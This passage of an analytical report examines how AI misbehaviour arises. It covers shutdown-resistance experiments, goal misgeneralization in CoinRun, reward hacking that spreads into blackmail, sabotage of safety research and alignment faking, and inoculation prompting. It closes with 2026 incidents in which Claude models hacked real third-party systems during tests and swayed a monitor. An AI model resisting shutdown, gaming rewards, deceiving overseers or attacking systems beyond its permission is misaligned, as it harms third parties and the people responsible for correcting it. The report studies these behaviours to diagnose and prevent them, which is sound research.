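Researchers have partly traced the origin of one power-like behaviour, resistance to shutdown. In the Palisade Research experiment mentioned earlier, models worked through a series of maths problems and saw a notice that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that Palisade tested 13 models and the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

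Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose 2025 follow-up Thorstad also discusses, set out to learn whether models did this to survive or because their instructions conflicted. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
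| Told that the shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task | 100% |

The 7 percent is not comparable with Palisade's figures. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a failure whenever the model did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, even if it only looked at some files first.

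The last row is what one would expect from a system that stays on only to finish its task, since the problems were done and the model had no task left to finish. A model that valued survival for itself should have resisted when threatened with replacement, but the threat made no difference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning suggests a further explanation. It considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of its failures under the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the much rarer failures after a warning.

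Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions but provides little evidence about self-preservation, which seems right for these models. If so, the immediate fault was in the instructions, and the behaviour alone doesn't reveal a specification error or a learned-goal error. Training may still have contributed, perhaps by rewarding task completion so heavily that a model told to allow a shutdown still hesitated in 16 percent of runs, but nobody varied the training to test this.

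Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. They disagreed about whether clear instructions reliably solve the problem. According to Thorstad, a request to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when told that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found that they worked less well than their own prompts, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

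Thorstad takes the results as weak evidence for catastrophic risk, partly because nothing harmful was at stake and partly because the problem lay largely with Grok 4. But the problem was largely limited to Grok 4 only after the models were explicitly told to comply. Before that, all three of the most capable models usually resisted.

Other critics object to the emphasis on a survival drive. Under the instrumental argument, a system resists shutdown *because* it has a task to finish, so showing that it resisted for the sake of the task confirms the argument. Telling a system to allow shutdown also doesn't rule out other unwanted actions that would help it finish the task. Nanda replied that people can control a goal given in a prompt by adding constraints to the same prompt, but can't do this as easily with a goal that a model carries from one setting to another. The disagreement is partly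 about whether training on longer tasks will give models goals that persist across settings.

A later test applied the same idea to Anthropic's blackmail scenario and two related ones. General warnings not to harm people had little effect, but an explicit order of priorities reduced harmful behaviour, and more specific versions worked better. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did worst and tended to treat the scenarios as puzzles. The good results are hard to interpret because Claude usually recognised that it was being tested.

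Task completion can't easily explain everything that looks like self-preservation. Fortune (2026) reported in April on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human data, in which people protect those they care about and sometimes strangers. If so, the behaviour could have come from pre-training, without any reward for survival or any inference that another model's survival would be useful.

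## The case for separating the two errors

Rajamanoharan and Nanda found out how much the instructions contributed to shutdown resistance by rewriting the instructions and leaving the rest of the environment alone. Other researchers have done something similar with rewards and training data, and their experiments are the best evidence for separating specification errors from learned-goal errors. The argument for doing so has three premises:

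1. Either error can occur without the other.
2. They call for different remedies and different tests.
3. A list that doesn't mark them invites wrong conclusions, such as that a better reward would cure every item, or that the items are independent and their risks add up.

If all of these are true, an overview of rogue AI should identify which error each of its examples contains. The table sorts the main experiments by whether the specified objective and the learned goal matched what the developers intended.

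| Specified objective | Right goal learned | Wrong goal learned |
|---|---|---|
| Right | CoinRun agents that trained with the coin in varied places | CoinRun agents that trained with the coin always at the end; perhaps the "perfect labels" experiment |
| Wrong | In part, models that trained on faulty answers but later behaved better than those answers | Models whose reward hacking spread into other misbehaviour |

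A system can have a wrong objective and a wrong goal but only one error. The healthcare software learned to predict costs, exactly as its objective specified, so its only error was in the specification. When a system learns the right goal from a wrong objective, that is a learned-goal error, though a welcome one. An example is the robot that cleaned floors even though it earned points for the weight of its bag.

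### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The standard example of a learned-goal error without a specification error comes from the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end.

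To check this result, the researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would still bump into it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely. It wasn't heading for the wall either, since it ran through a permeable wall all 114 times.

The most important check changed the training levels but kept the reward the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and more random placement helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* later confirmed that more varied levels prevent the error. A better reward could not have prevented it, because the agent was already rewarded only for getting the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy that kept the reward unchanged. After training on the usual levels, its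 agent continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about rewards there, and learned to pursue the coin.

In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The reward had been correct in every training maze, but the agent could have earned it by seeking either the colour or the shape.

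Langosco and colleagues also point out that a system exploiting a bad reward scores highly on it, while one that has learned the wrong goal from a good reward scores poorly. The boat in the lagoon outscored human players, whereas an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level scores zero. Developers can therefore use the score to test which error has occurred.

### Followers, woodcutters and a shoplifting question

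The experiment with shields was one of five examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Another concerns an agent that a different team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a bot often visited the spheres in the right order alongside the agent, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe its own penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

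Another agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, with no switch from training to use. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always earned it more reward. Once it was skilful, it cleared almost all the trees, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period with hardly any reward. The agent's own success created the new situation, and learning from the same reward eventually corrected its goal.

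The two examples with language models are harder to classify. In one, Gopher's prompt contained ten sums, each with two unknown numbers that it had to ask the user for. When it had to work out 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Gopher generalized wrongly from correct examples, but those examples were in the prompt and did not shape its weights, so they weren't a specified objective in this report's sense.

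InstructGPT, an early chatbot, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If its training had included few harmful questions, it may have learned to be informative in general, which would be a learned-goal error. But its developers had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so training may have directly rewarded answers like this one. One of the developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were inconsistent. *Goal Misgeneralization* leaves open which error occurred. Either could have produced the shoplifting advice, but the ratings of answers to similar questions would show which one did.

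Learned-goal errors can therefore occur alone. But the researchers designed many of these examples to produce the error, and say the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

### Perfect labels

In CoinRun, the agent went wrong because the test levels differed from the training levels. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to teach a model to cheat on the same kind of problems it had trained on, using only training answers that didn't cheat.

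The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. At first, the system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong one, and it cheated 28 percent of the time. The researchers used an AI judge to remove the cheating answers, then checked the rest themselves and removed two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 answers whose programs did not special-case the wrong test. They trained the model on these answers after removing the encouragement to cheat from the prompt.

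On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before training. A control model trained on honest answers with the original prompt still in place cheated less than before. The increase therefore depended on pairing a neutral prompt with answers the model had written under pressure to cheat.

Training on the same answers raised GPT-4o's cheating rate but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. However, every model cheated more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it. Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

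The likely explanation is that, although the programs were honest, the model was also learning to think about cheating from the reasoning it wrote before each one. In half of the 146 answers it mentioned the test cases, in 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it noted that one was wrong. In one answer, it considered building in a workaround for the wrong results before deciding to write the correct program first.

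### Were the labels perfect?

A critic can reply that this was a specification error after all. The judge checked the programs but not the reasoning, and the model was trained to reproduce both. Around 47 of the 146 answers contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and the loss rewarded the model for imitating those sentences as much as the code. This report counts the loss as part of the specified objective, so some of the fault was in the objective.

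*Right Answer, Wrong Method* takes a similar view of reward hacking in general. The 2026 paper conjectures that models learn to find answers by searching and checking, rather than deriving them, because a reward for correct final answers treats both methods the same. It proposes penalizing bad methods as well as bad results, which means changing the reward.

The critic seems to be mostly right about this experiment, and CoinRun is much better evidence that a learned-goal error can occur alone. But if every thought that a developer failed to check counted as a specification error, hardly any learned-goal errors would be left, because no score covers everything inside a system. More checks would still leave some of it unchecked. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a reward that includes a monitor of the model's reasoning is a new reward that is still imperfect,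 since the monitor may miss reasoning that the model has disguised.

An experiment could answer the narrower question of whether the model would still have cheated more if it had trained on the programs alone. If so, honest programs would have been enough to teach the habit, and it would be hard to defend calling the increase a specification error. If the increase disappeared, the reasoning text caused it, and developers should filter that text too. Several readers suggested this test, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable.

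Readers also questioned whether the training and test conditions matched. The problems came from the same source, but the researchers filtered the training answers and could not filter the model's test answers. Filtering might also favour problems where cheating is unnatural, though the researchers reduced this risk by sampling ten answers per problem and looking for an honest one.

### Faulty answers that teach less harm

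Sometimes developers know that their training data is faulty but can't afford to replace it. Two groups independently found a way to limit what a model learns from such data, and published it as "inoculation prompting" in October 2025. During training, developers instruct the model to produce the faulty behavior. Most of that behavior disappears when they remove the instruction after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which every training answer was a program that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. Training on such answers normally teaches a model to write similar programs. But when the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model wrote correct programs more often when it later got ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than it had before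 any training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. It presumably learned from the same answers to follow instructions and write valid code.

Any difference between training and test prompts might weaken a habit, so Wichers and colleagues also trained models with irrelevant instructions as a control, such as not to write in the language C#. These worked much worse. Asking for good behaviour only at test time also worked less well.

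The method also helped in three other settings: misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who were always right, and rude replies on Reddit. Small changes in wording could alter its effect. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the settings where this could be measured. Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

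Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws may also start giving malicious advice. They trained models on three narrow datasets that cause this, and told them during training, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. A placebo prompt about writing code that didn't mention any flaw made little difference.

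The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, however, so they hadn't learned the right goal, even though they hadn't learned the wider fault either. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less.

Inoculation may not be a clean case of a right goal learned from a wrong objective, because it arguably corrects the objective. A program that works on only one test is a bad answer to an ordinary request but a good answer to a request for exactly that, so the developers have fixed the question instead of the answer. Wichers and colleagues describe their method in nearly these terms. But the training examples contained no ordinary requests, so they didn't specify how the model should answer one. Developers influenced how it would answer them by changing the framing of the training examples, while leaving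 every faulty answer in place.

### How inoculated models can still misbehave

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found that the protection from inoculation is incomplete. Inoculated models that behaved well on the usual questions often misbehaved when prompts resembled the ones used in training. A harmless system prompt could trigger this if it had a similar form to the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. Training a model on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

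Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in other common remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in its training.

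Choosing an inoculation prompt is also difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which develops an alternative to these prompts, reports that the prompts often failed to elicit the bad behaviour before training, perhaps because the original models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

### Reward hacking that spreads

In the insecure-code experiments, the researchers chose the bad answers themselves. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studies what happens when a model discovers bad answers through reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid et al. used coding environments from Anthropic's own training, with loopholes the model could exploit, and added synthetic documents to the training.

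Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked against these behaviors: preventing reward hacking, making safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting.

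Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected results. The system prompt contained hints about both tricks. They trained the model five times in each condition.

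They then measured misbehaviour unrelated to passing tests. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor scored the model on eight other measures, including deceiving users. The overall score was the average of all ten.

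| Training condition | Reward hacking | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes left open | Learned | Clearly higher, with scores of 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loopholes left open, with an inoculation prompt | Learned | About as low as without hacking |
| Loopholes patched | Not learned | Low |

The patched environment is the important control. The same model, given the same kind of training there, did not develop the wider misbehaviour, so reinforcement learning on programming problems did not cause it by itself. The misbehaviour also rose at about the time the model started to hack, and it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

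Other replications have had less clear results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour varied between models and between runs. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, and a prompt asking for hacks led to the most misbehaviour on average. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the rates were so low and the error bars so wide that these results are weak evidence about inoculation.

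*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no misaligned persona, but successful hacking was very rare in those training runs, so they were a weak test of whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. Overall, the evidence shows that a flawed reward can cause wider misbehaviour in some models and training setups, but doesn't always.

### One error causing the other

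This result seems to undermine the distinction between the two errors. If a bad reward causes the wider misbehaviour, and patching the reward prevents it, one might say that the only error was in the reward. Calling the misbehaviour a learned-goal error would then count an effect of the reward error as a second error.

But Jose and Stastny's environment rewarded only passing tests, so blackmail or framing a colleague would have earned nothing. A model could have learned to cheat on tests and nothing else, as the inoculated models did. Explaining why one model only cheated on tests while another also misbehaved more widely requires looking at how each generalized from the same score. Inoculation also changed the wider misbehaviour without patching any loopholes. Since developers can leave the specification error in place and still prevent the learned-goal error, it makes sense to name both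 errors and the causal link between them.

Improving the learned goal doesn't make a bad reward safe, though. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then gave it reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The same reinforcement learning raised the original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible problems from 3 to 38 percent. The models that had learned the constitution still learned to hack, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of their hacks. These models did hack less on simple writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments, so the constitution training had some benefit.

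Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, it misbehaved more than the models without this preparation, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. A developer who relied on asking the model about hacking would have wrongly concluded that the documents had prevented the wider misbehaviour.

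These experiments support the premise that the two errors have different remedies, although patching a reward can prevent both when one causes the other. Patching can't help a CoinRun agent whose reward was already correct. Changing the framing can limit what a model learns from a bad reward, but the model still hacks the reward.

### What an unmarked list invites

CoinRun shows that a better reward would not fix every item on the rogue-AI list. Even when a bad reward caused the problem, correcting the reward may not fix a model that has already trained on it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests, but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

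Adding the risks of proxy gaming and deception can count the same model twice. Suppose a developer trains 100 models in an environment with a loophole. Twenty learn to game the reward, and in ten of those the habit spreads into deceiving people. Patching the loophole would prevent both problems. Someone who treats proxy gaming (20 percent) and deception (10 percent) as separate risks might add them and conclude that 30 models went wrong, when only 20 did. Someone who treats them as independent would expect two models to have both problems (20 percent of 10 percent), when ten do.

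It is much less certain that the rogue-AI list leads readers to these conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that a better reward would solve everything, or that the risks under their four headings can be added up. They discuss intrinsification under two of the headings, which suggests some overlap. Nobody seems to have tested what readers infer. Marking the two errors wouldn't prevent the mistake of adding risks, and might even encourage it, since separated errors look independent. This premise has the least support of the three, and that support is also a reason to say which problems cause which.

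### What a developer should do

A developer who sees a system misbehave can first check how the training reward scores that behaviour. If it scores well, as circling in the lagoon did, the reward needs repair. Retraining from a copy saved before the system learned to exploit the reward would be safer than training the current system further on good examples, because in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, what the models had learned stayed well hidden.

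If the behaviour scores badly, more of the same training may not help, and the developer should look for what the training situations had in common. In CoinRun, the coin was always in the same position, and moving it in a few levels made a large difference. A little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until they had spread the cheese over a large area. *Goal Misgeneralization* also suggests training systems to keep track of several goals consistent with their training, and to ask a person when those goals conflict. Such a system might ask too often to be useful, but the agent that had learned to find a yellow line could have asked whether to look for lines or yellow things.

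Sometimes the score doesn't apply to the behaviour, as a count of passed tests doesn't measure blackmail. The developer then has to train a second copy with the loophole patched, as Jose and Stastny did, and see whether the blackmail disappears. If it does, the reward was at least part of the cause. If the developer can't patch every loophole, an inoculation prompt may limit the damage, but the developer will need to test the finished model with prompts that look like its training prompts as well as with ordinary ones.

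Even when both the reward and the behaviour look right, the developer needs to test outside the training distribution, because an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level behave identically until somebody moves the coin. But knowing what to change in a test is difficult. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

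## The case for one undivided list

Dubiński and colleagues could trace the poisonous answers to the recipes because they had put the poison in the recipes themselves. Most people who have to judge an AI system see only what it does, and they can use a list of behaviours straight away. Hendrycks and colleagues knew about the inner-outer distinction and also had their own reasons for not sorting failures by origin.

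### What Hendrycks and Woodside set aside

A year before the overview, Hendrycks and Woodside described the learned-goal error in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a guide to research topics ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They wrote that a system's written objective may not be the one it "operationally pursues". They called the goals that take over "intrasystem goals" and counted mesa-optimization as a case of this. Much the same happens in a company when a department puts its own target ahead of the company's.

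Hendrycks and Woodside left the topic off their main list because they thought AI would have to become more capable before anyone could make progress on it. Researchers could instead study which solutions training algorithms tend to favour, but theorists had already worked hard on that in the late 2010s, and the pair rated its prospects as low. They also left proxy gaming off the main list because they saw it as a mixture of existing fields, such as anomaly detection (the search for unusual inputs or behaviour), and not yet a field of its own.

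That was a reasonable way to choose research projects, but the reason for it has weakened. Langosco and colleagues had already produced learned-goal errors in small games by then, and researchers have since studied them in language models that anyone can download. Also, a problem that is hard to work on may still be worth explaining to general readers.

### Sorting by the kind of protection

In the chapter on single systems in his 2025 textbook, Hendrycks arranges the dangers by the area of safety research that deals with them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect these areas to an equation from ordinary risk analysis:

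$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how much contact people or property have with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, or vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact.

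| Research area | What it mainly reduces | Items the textbook discusses there |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Proxy gaming |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Emergent goals, including intrinsified ones |
| Alignment | Hazard | Deception and power-seeking |
| Systemic safety | All three | None of these |

Proxy gaming fits under robustness because it exploits weaknesses in a proxy. Hendrycks and Woodside imagine one AI that encodes a proxy for human values and another that tries to score well on it. If the proxy has no weaknesses to exploit, the second AI can score well only by doing what the proxy was meant to reward. Emergent goals fit under monitoring because developers have to notice an unexpected goal before they can do anything about it.

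This arrangement is useful because many protections work whatever caused the danger. Suppose a model tries to break into a computer system in 20 percent of its tests, 10 percent of tests are connected to the internet, and half of the attempts in connected tests succeed. The model then damages a real system in 1 percent of tests. If the developers reduce the share of connected tests to 1 percent, the damage falls to 0.1 percent, whether the model learned to attack from a bad reward or in spite of a good one. To reduce the 20 percent, however, they have to change the rewards or the training situations, and it helps to know which. The factors also affect each other, since a model that can break out of its test environment increases its own exposure to real systems.

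Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the risk by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lose control of a strong AI, that ability may be zero, in which case the risk has no limit. This is a good reason to put every route to losing control in one chapter, but the chapter could still show where each route starts.

The areas also don't match the remedies closely. US healthcare software used cost as a stand-in for need, and making its predictions harder to exploit would not have helped, because nobody was exploiting them. Monitoring might reveal that an agent hoards keys, but its developers would still need to train it in different mazes to stop the hoarding.

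### Why safety engineers distrust root causes

Hendrycks and Mazeika also make the more principled argument that analysts should ask how various factors contributed to a failure. Older methods of analysing accidents trace a chain of events back to a single root cause, but complex systems have feedback loops and many causes that act together. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples include competition, the safety team's resources, and operators who ignore alarms because they get too many.

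They were defending research that reduces risk indirectly, not discussing the inner-outer split, but their argument easily extends to it. Suppose a company releases a model that deceives its users. The reward had a loophole, testers had seen signs of trouble, and managers had cut the tests short because a rival was about to launch. Someone who classifies this as a "specification error" may fix the loophole without ever asking about the tests.

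That would be a careless use of the term, though, because finding a specification error doesn't rule out other gaps or bad management. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the loophole and the way the model generalized from it both contributed to the wider misbehaviour, and the researchers could change either. Air crash investigators can likewise report a cracked bolt and a rushed inspection without calling either the root cause. If they reported only that the plane lost height, their findings wouldn't help prevent another crash.

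Four separate headings can hide interactions too. Hendrycks and Woodside cite a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as a possible criticism of research into the insides of neural networks. She warns that people who take a complex system apart to study it often wrongly assume that the parts operate independently and that separating them doesn't distort the whole. Readers could make the same assumption about proxy gaming and deception, so if distrust of simple causes counts against the split, it also counts against the four headings.

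### The chisel and the statue

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) objects to the split for a different reason. He mainly criticizes a plan for building safe AI in which developers write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks each step is either needlessly hard or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

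On this view, a loss function is a tool for changing a network. Rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. The reward therefore doesn't have to express the goal that developers want the network to learn.

In Turner's example, people want an AI to make diamonds. If a judge scores the AI's plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce, and training makes the AI care only about that score, it will look for plans that fool the judge. An AI that cared about diamonds would be much better, even though it would not have adopted the objective it was trained on. Turner argues that human values likewise grew out of the brain's reward circuitry without becoming a desire for its output.

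A little notation shows how much of the split this removes. Let $I$ be the intended goal, $S$ the specified objective and $G$ the learned goal, and let $d$ be the distance between any two of them. Nobody can measure such distances, but any ordinary notion of distance obeys

$$d(I, G) \le d(I, S) + d(S, G)$$

If both gaps on the right are small, the system's goal is close to what people want. But the goal can also be close to what people want when both gaps are large, as with the cleaning robot that earned points for the weight of its bag and learned to clean floors. Turner is therefore right that closing both gaps isn't the only way to get a good system.

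The same inequality explains why the split is still useful for diagnosis. When a robot empties the flowerpots, the distance on the left is large, so at least one gap on the right must be large too, and its developers have good reason to ask which. Turner's essay leaves room for this use because it does not criticize every version of the split equally. It quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that people can generally look at a system and call one part outer alignment and another inner alignment. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan like the one Turner attacks.

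Turner's argument doesn't support an undivided list either. Turner encourages researchers to speculate in more detail about what each reward does to a network and how the result will generalize, and the four headings leave that out.

### Whether inner failures are really outer ones

Some critics accept the definitions but argue that, under them, most inner failures are outer failures. If a reward is right in every situation, and training finds the best policy for all those situations, the system will behave well whether or not it contains a planner with its own objective. With such a reward, an inner failure can do harm only because training was imperfect. If the training situations were too narrow, the critics count that as a fault in what the developers specified.

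Much of this disagreement is about what "the objective" includes. Consider a robot whose reward function gives 100 points for stepping on lava, although none of its training maps contain lava. After training, it comes across lava and walks through it.

| What counts as the objective | Agent that runs past the coin | Robot that walks through lava |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function as written | Learned-goal error | Specification error |
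| The function together with the training situations | Specification error | Specification error |
| Only the feedback the system received | Learned-goal error | Learned-goal error |

The last definition is the most useful for finding causes. The robot never received the 100 points, so they can't have caused it to walk through lava. But a developer would be unwise to ignore the faulty line in the reward function, because it would affect what the robot learns as soon as someone added lava to the training maps.

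The critics are right that the labels mean little until people agree on a definition, but that is a poor reason to merge the errors. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the reward was right, whether training covered the relevant situations, and whether the system learned to do well in the situations it met. The agent in CoinRun had the right reward and learned to do well in the situations it met, but its training didn't cover the relevant situations, which points directly to the remedy that Langosco and colleagues found. No real training run comes close to the perfect training on every situation that would eliminate learned-goal errors.

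### Where the split stops working

A milder criticism is that the inner-outer split works well for some systems and badly for others. Developers can change the training process and still end up with a system that does what people want. Both the reward and the learning can be imperfect, provided that developers judge the finished system directly. Much ordinary AI development works this way.

The division between inner and outer is also less clear when an AI reasons about its own training or helps change it. A model that has learned to value short programs over correct ones may pass that error on if it writes the tests that reward its successor, just as a flawed reward model passes its errors on to a chatbot. Investigators could still trace the error from one model to the next, but this would be much harder if a single system kept rewriting its own rewards while learning from them.

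Attempts to solve either the outer or the inner problem completely tend to run into the other. A reward that guarantees good behaviour beyond the training data must account for how the system generalizes, which is supposed to be the inner problem. The split also fits goal drift after training badly. Both are real limits of the distinction, but they are weaker reasons to drop it for a system that developers train on a known reward, freeze and then release.

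### Selection as an alternative to both schemes

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed another approach in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025). They start from the idea that training selects patterns of thought through the behaviour those patterns produce. To predict whether a model will have some motivation, they ask whether a model with that motivation would act in ways that lead training to keep it.

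Very different motivations can pass this test. A model might be motivated to get high reward or to be selected by training. It might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well in training to gain influence later. Or it might have a mix of narrower drives that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Selection doesn't favour one motivation over another when both lead to equally good scores, so the result also depends on which of them training tends to produce first.

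A single list can handle cases that are awkward for the other two schemes. A company that keeps replacing its frank customer-service agents with copies of its flattering ones is selecting behaviour, even though no agent's goals change and nobody has written an objective. The list also covers deception without treating it as a separate kind of failure, since a deceptive model is one whose behaviour protects its motives from being trained away.

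However, the inner-outer split doesn't entirely disappear. If the reward is for a full bag, a robot that fills the bag outscores one that only cleans floors, which is a specification error. If the reward is right but the test apartments contain no plants, the two robots score the same, which leaves room for a learned-goal error. Mallen and Shlegeris's model describes both cases in the same terms, but applying it requires knowing what training selected for, so it is no easier than the split to use on a transcript from an AI that someone else trained.

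### Labelling the break-ins of 2026

The practical argument for the undivided list is that people can name what a system did before they know why. Anthropic makes this argument for its case studies of misbehaving agents. Once researchers have described an agent that altered records or hid a code change, others can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

Real incidents provide a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to find a piece of secret information, called a flag, on a simulated target. The prompts didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

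Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into a third party's system, but stopped when it realized the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and then attacked someone else's machines.

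The four headings fit these cases poorly:

- Proxy gaming: the flag was a stand-in for hacking skill, but the real companies had no flag, so attacking them couldn't raise the score.
- Goal drift: the models changed targets, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task.
- Power-seeking: Mythos 5 looked for credentials and for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, though only as means to the flag.
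- Deception: the package was a trap for whoever installed it, but no model tried to conceal its actions from Anthropic.

Anthropic used two other labels, "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and "recklessness" (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). Both describe the incidents much better than anything on the rogue-AI list. Behavioural labels are useful here, but an investigator would need different ones from the four on that list.

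Even the better labels took some work. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's reasoning also swayed an automated monitor, which flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not.

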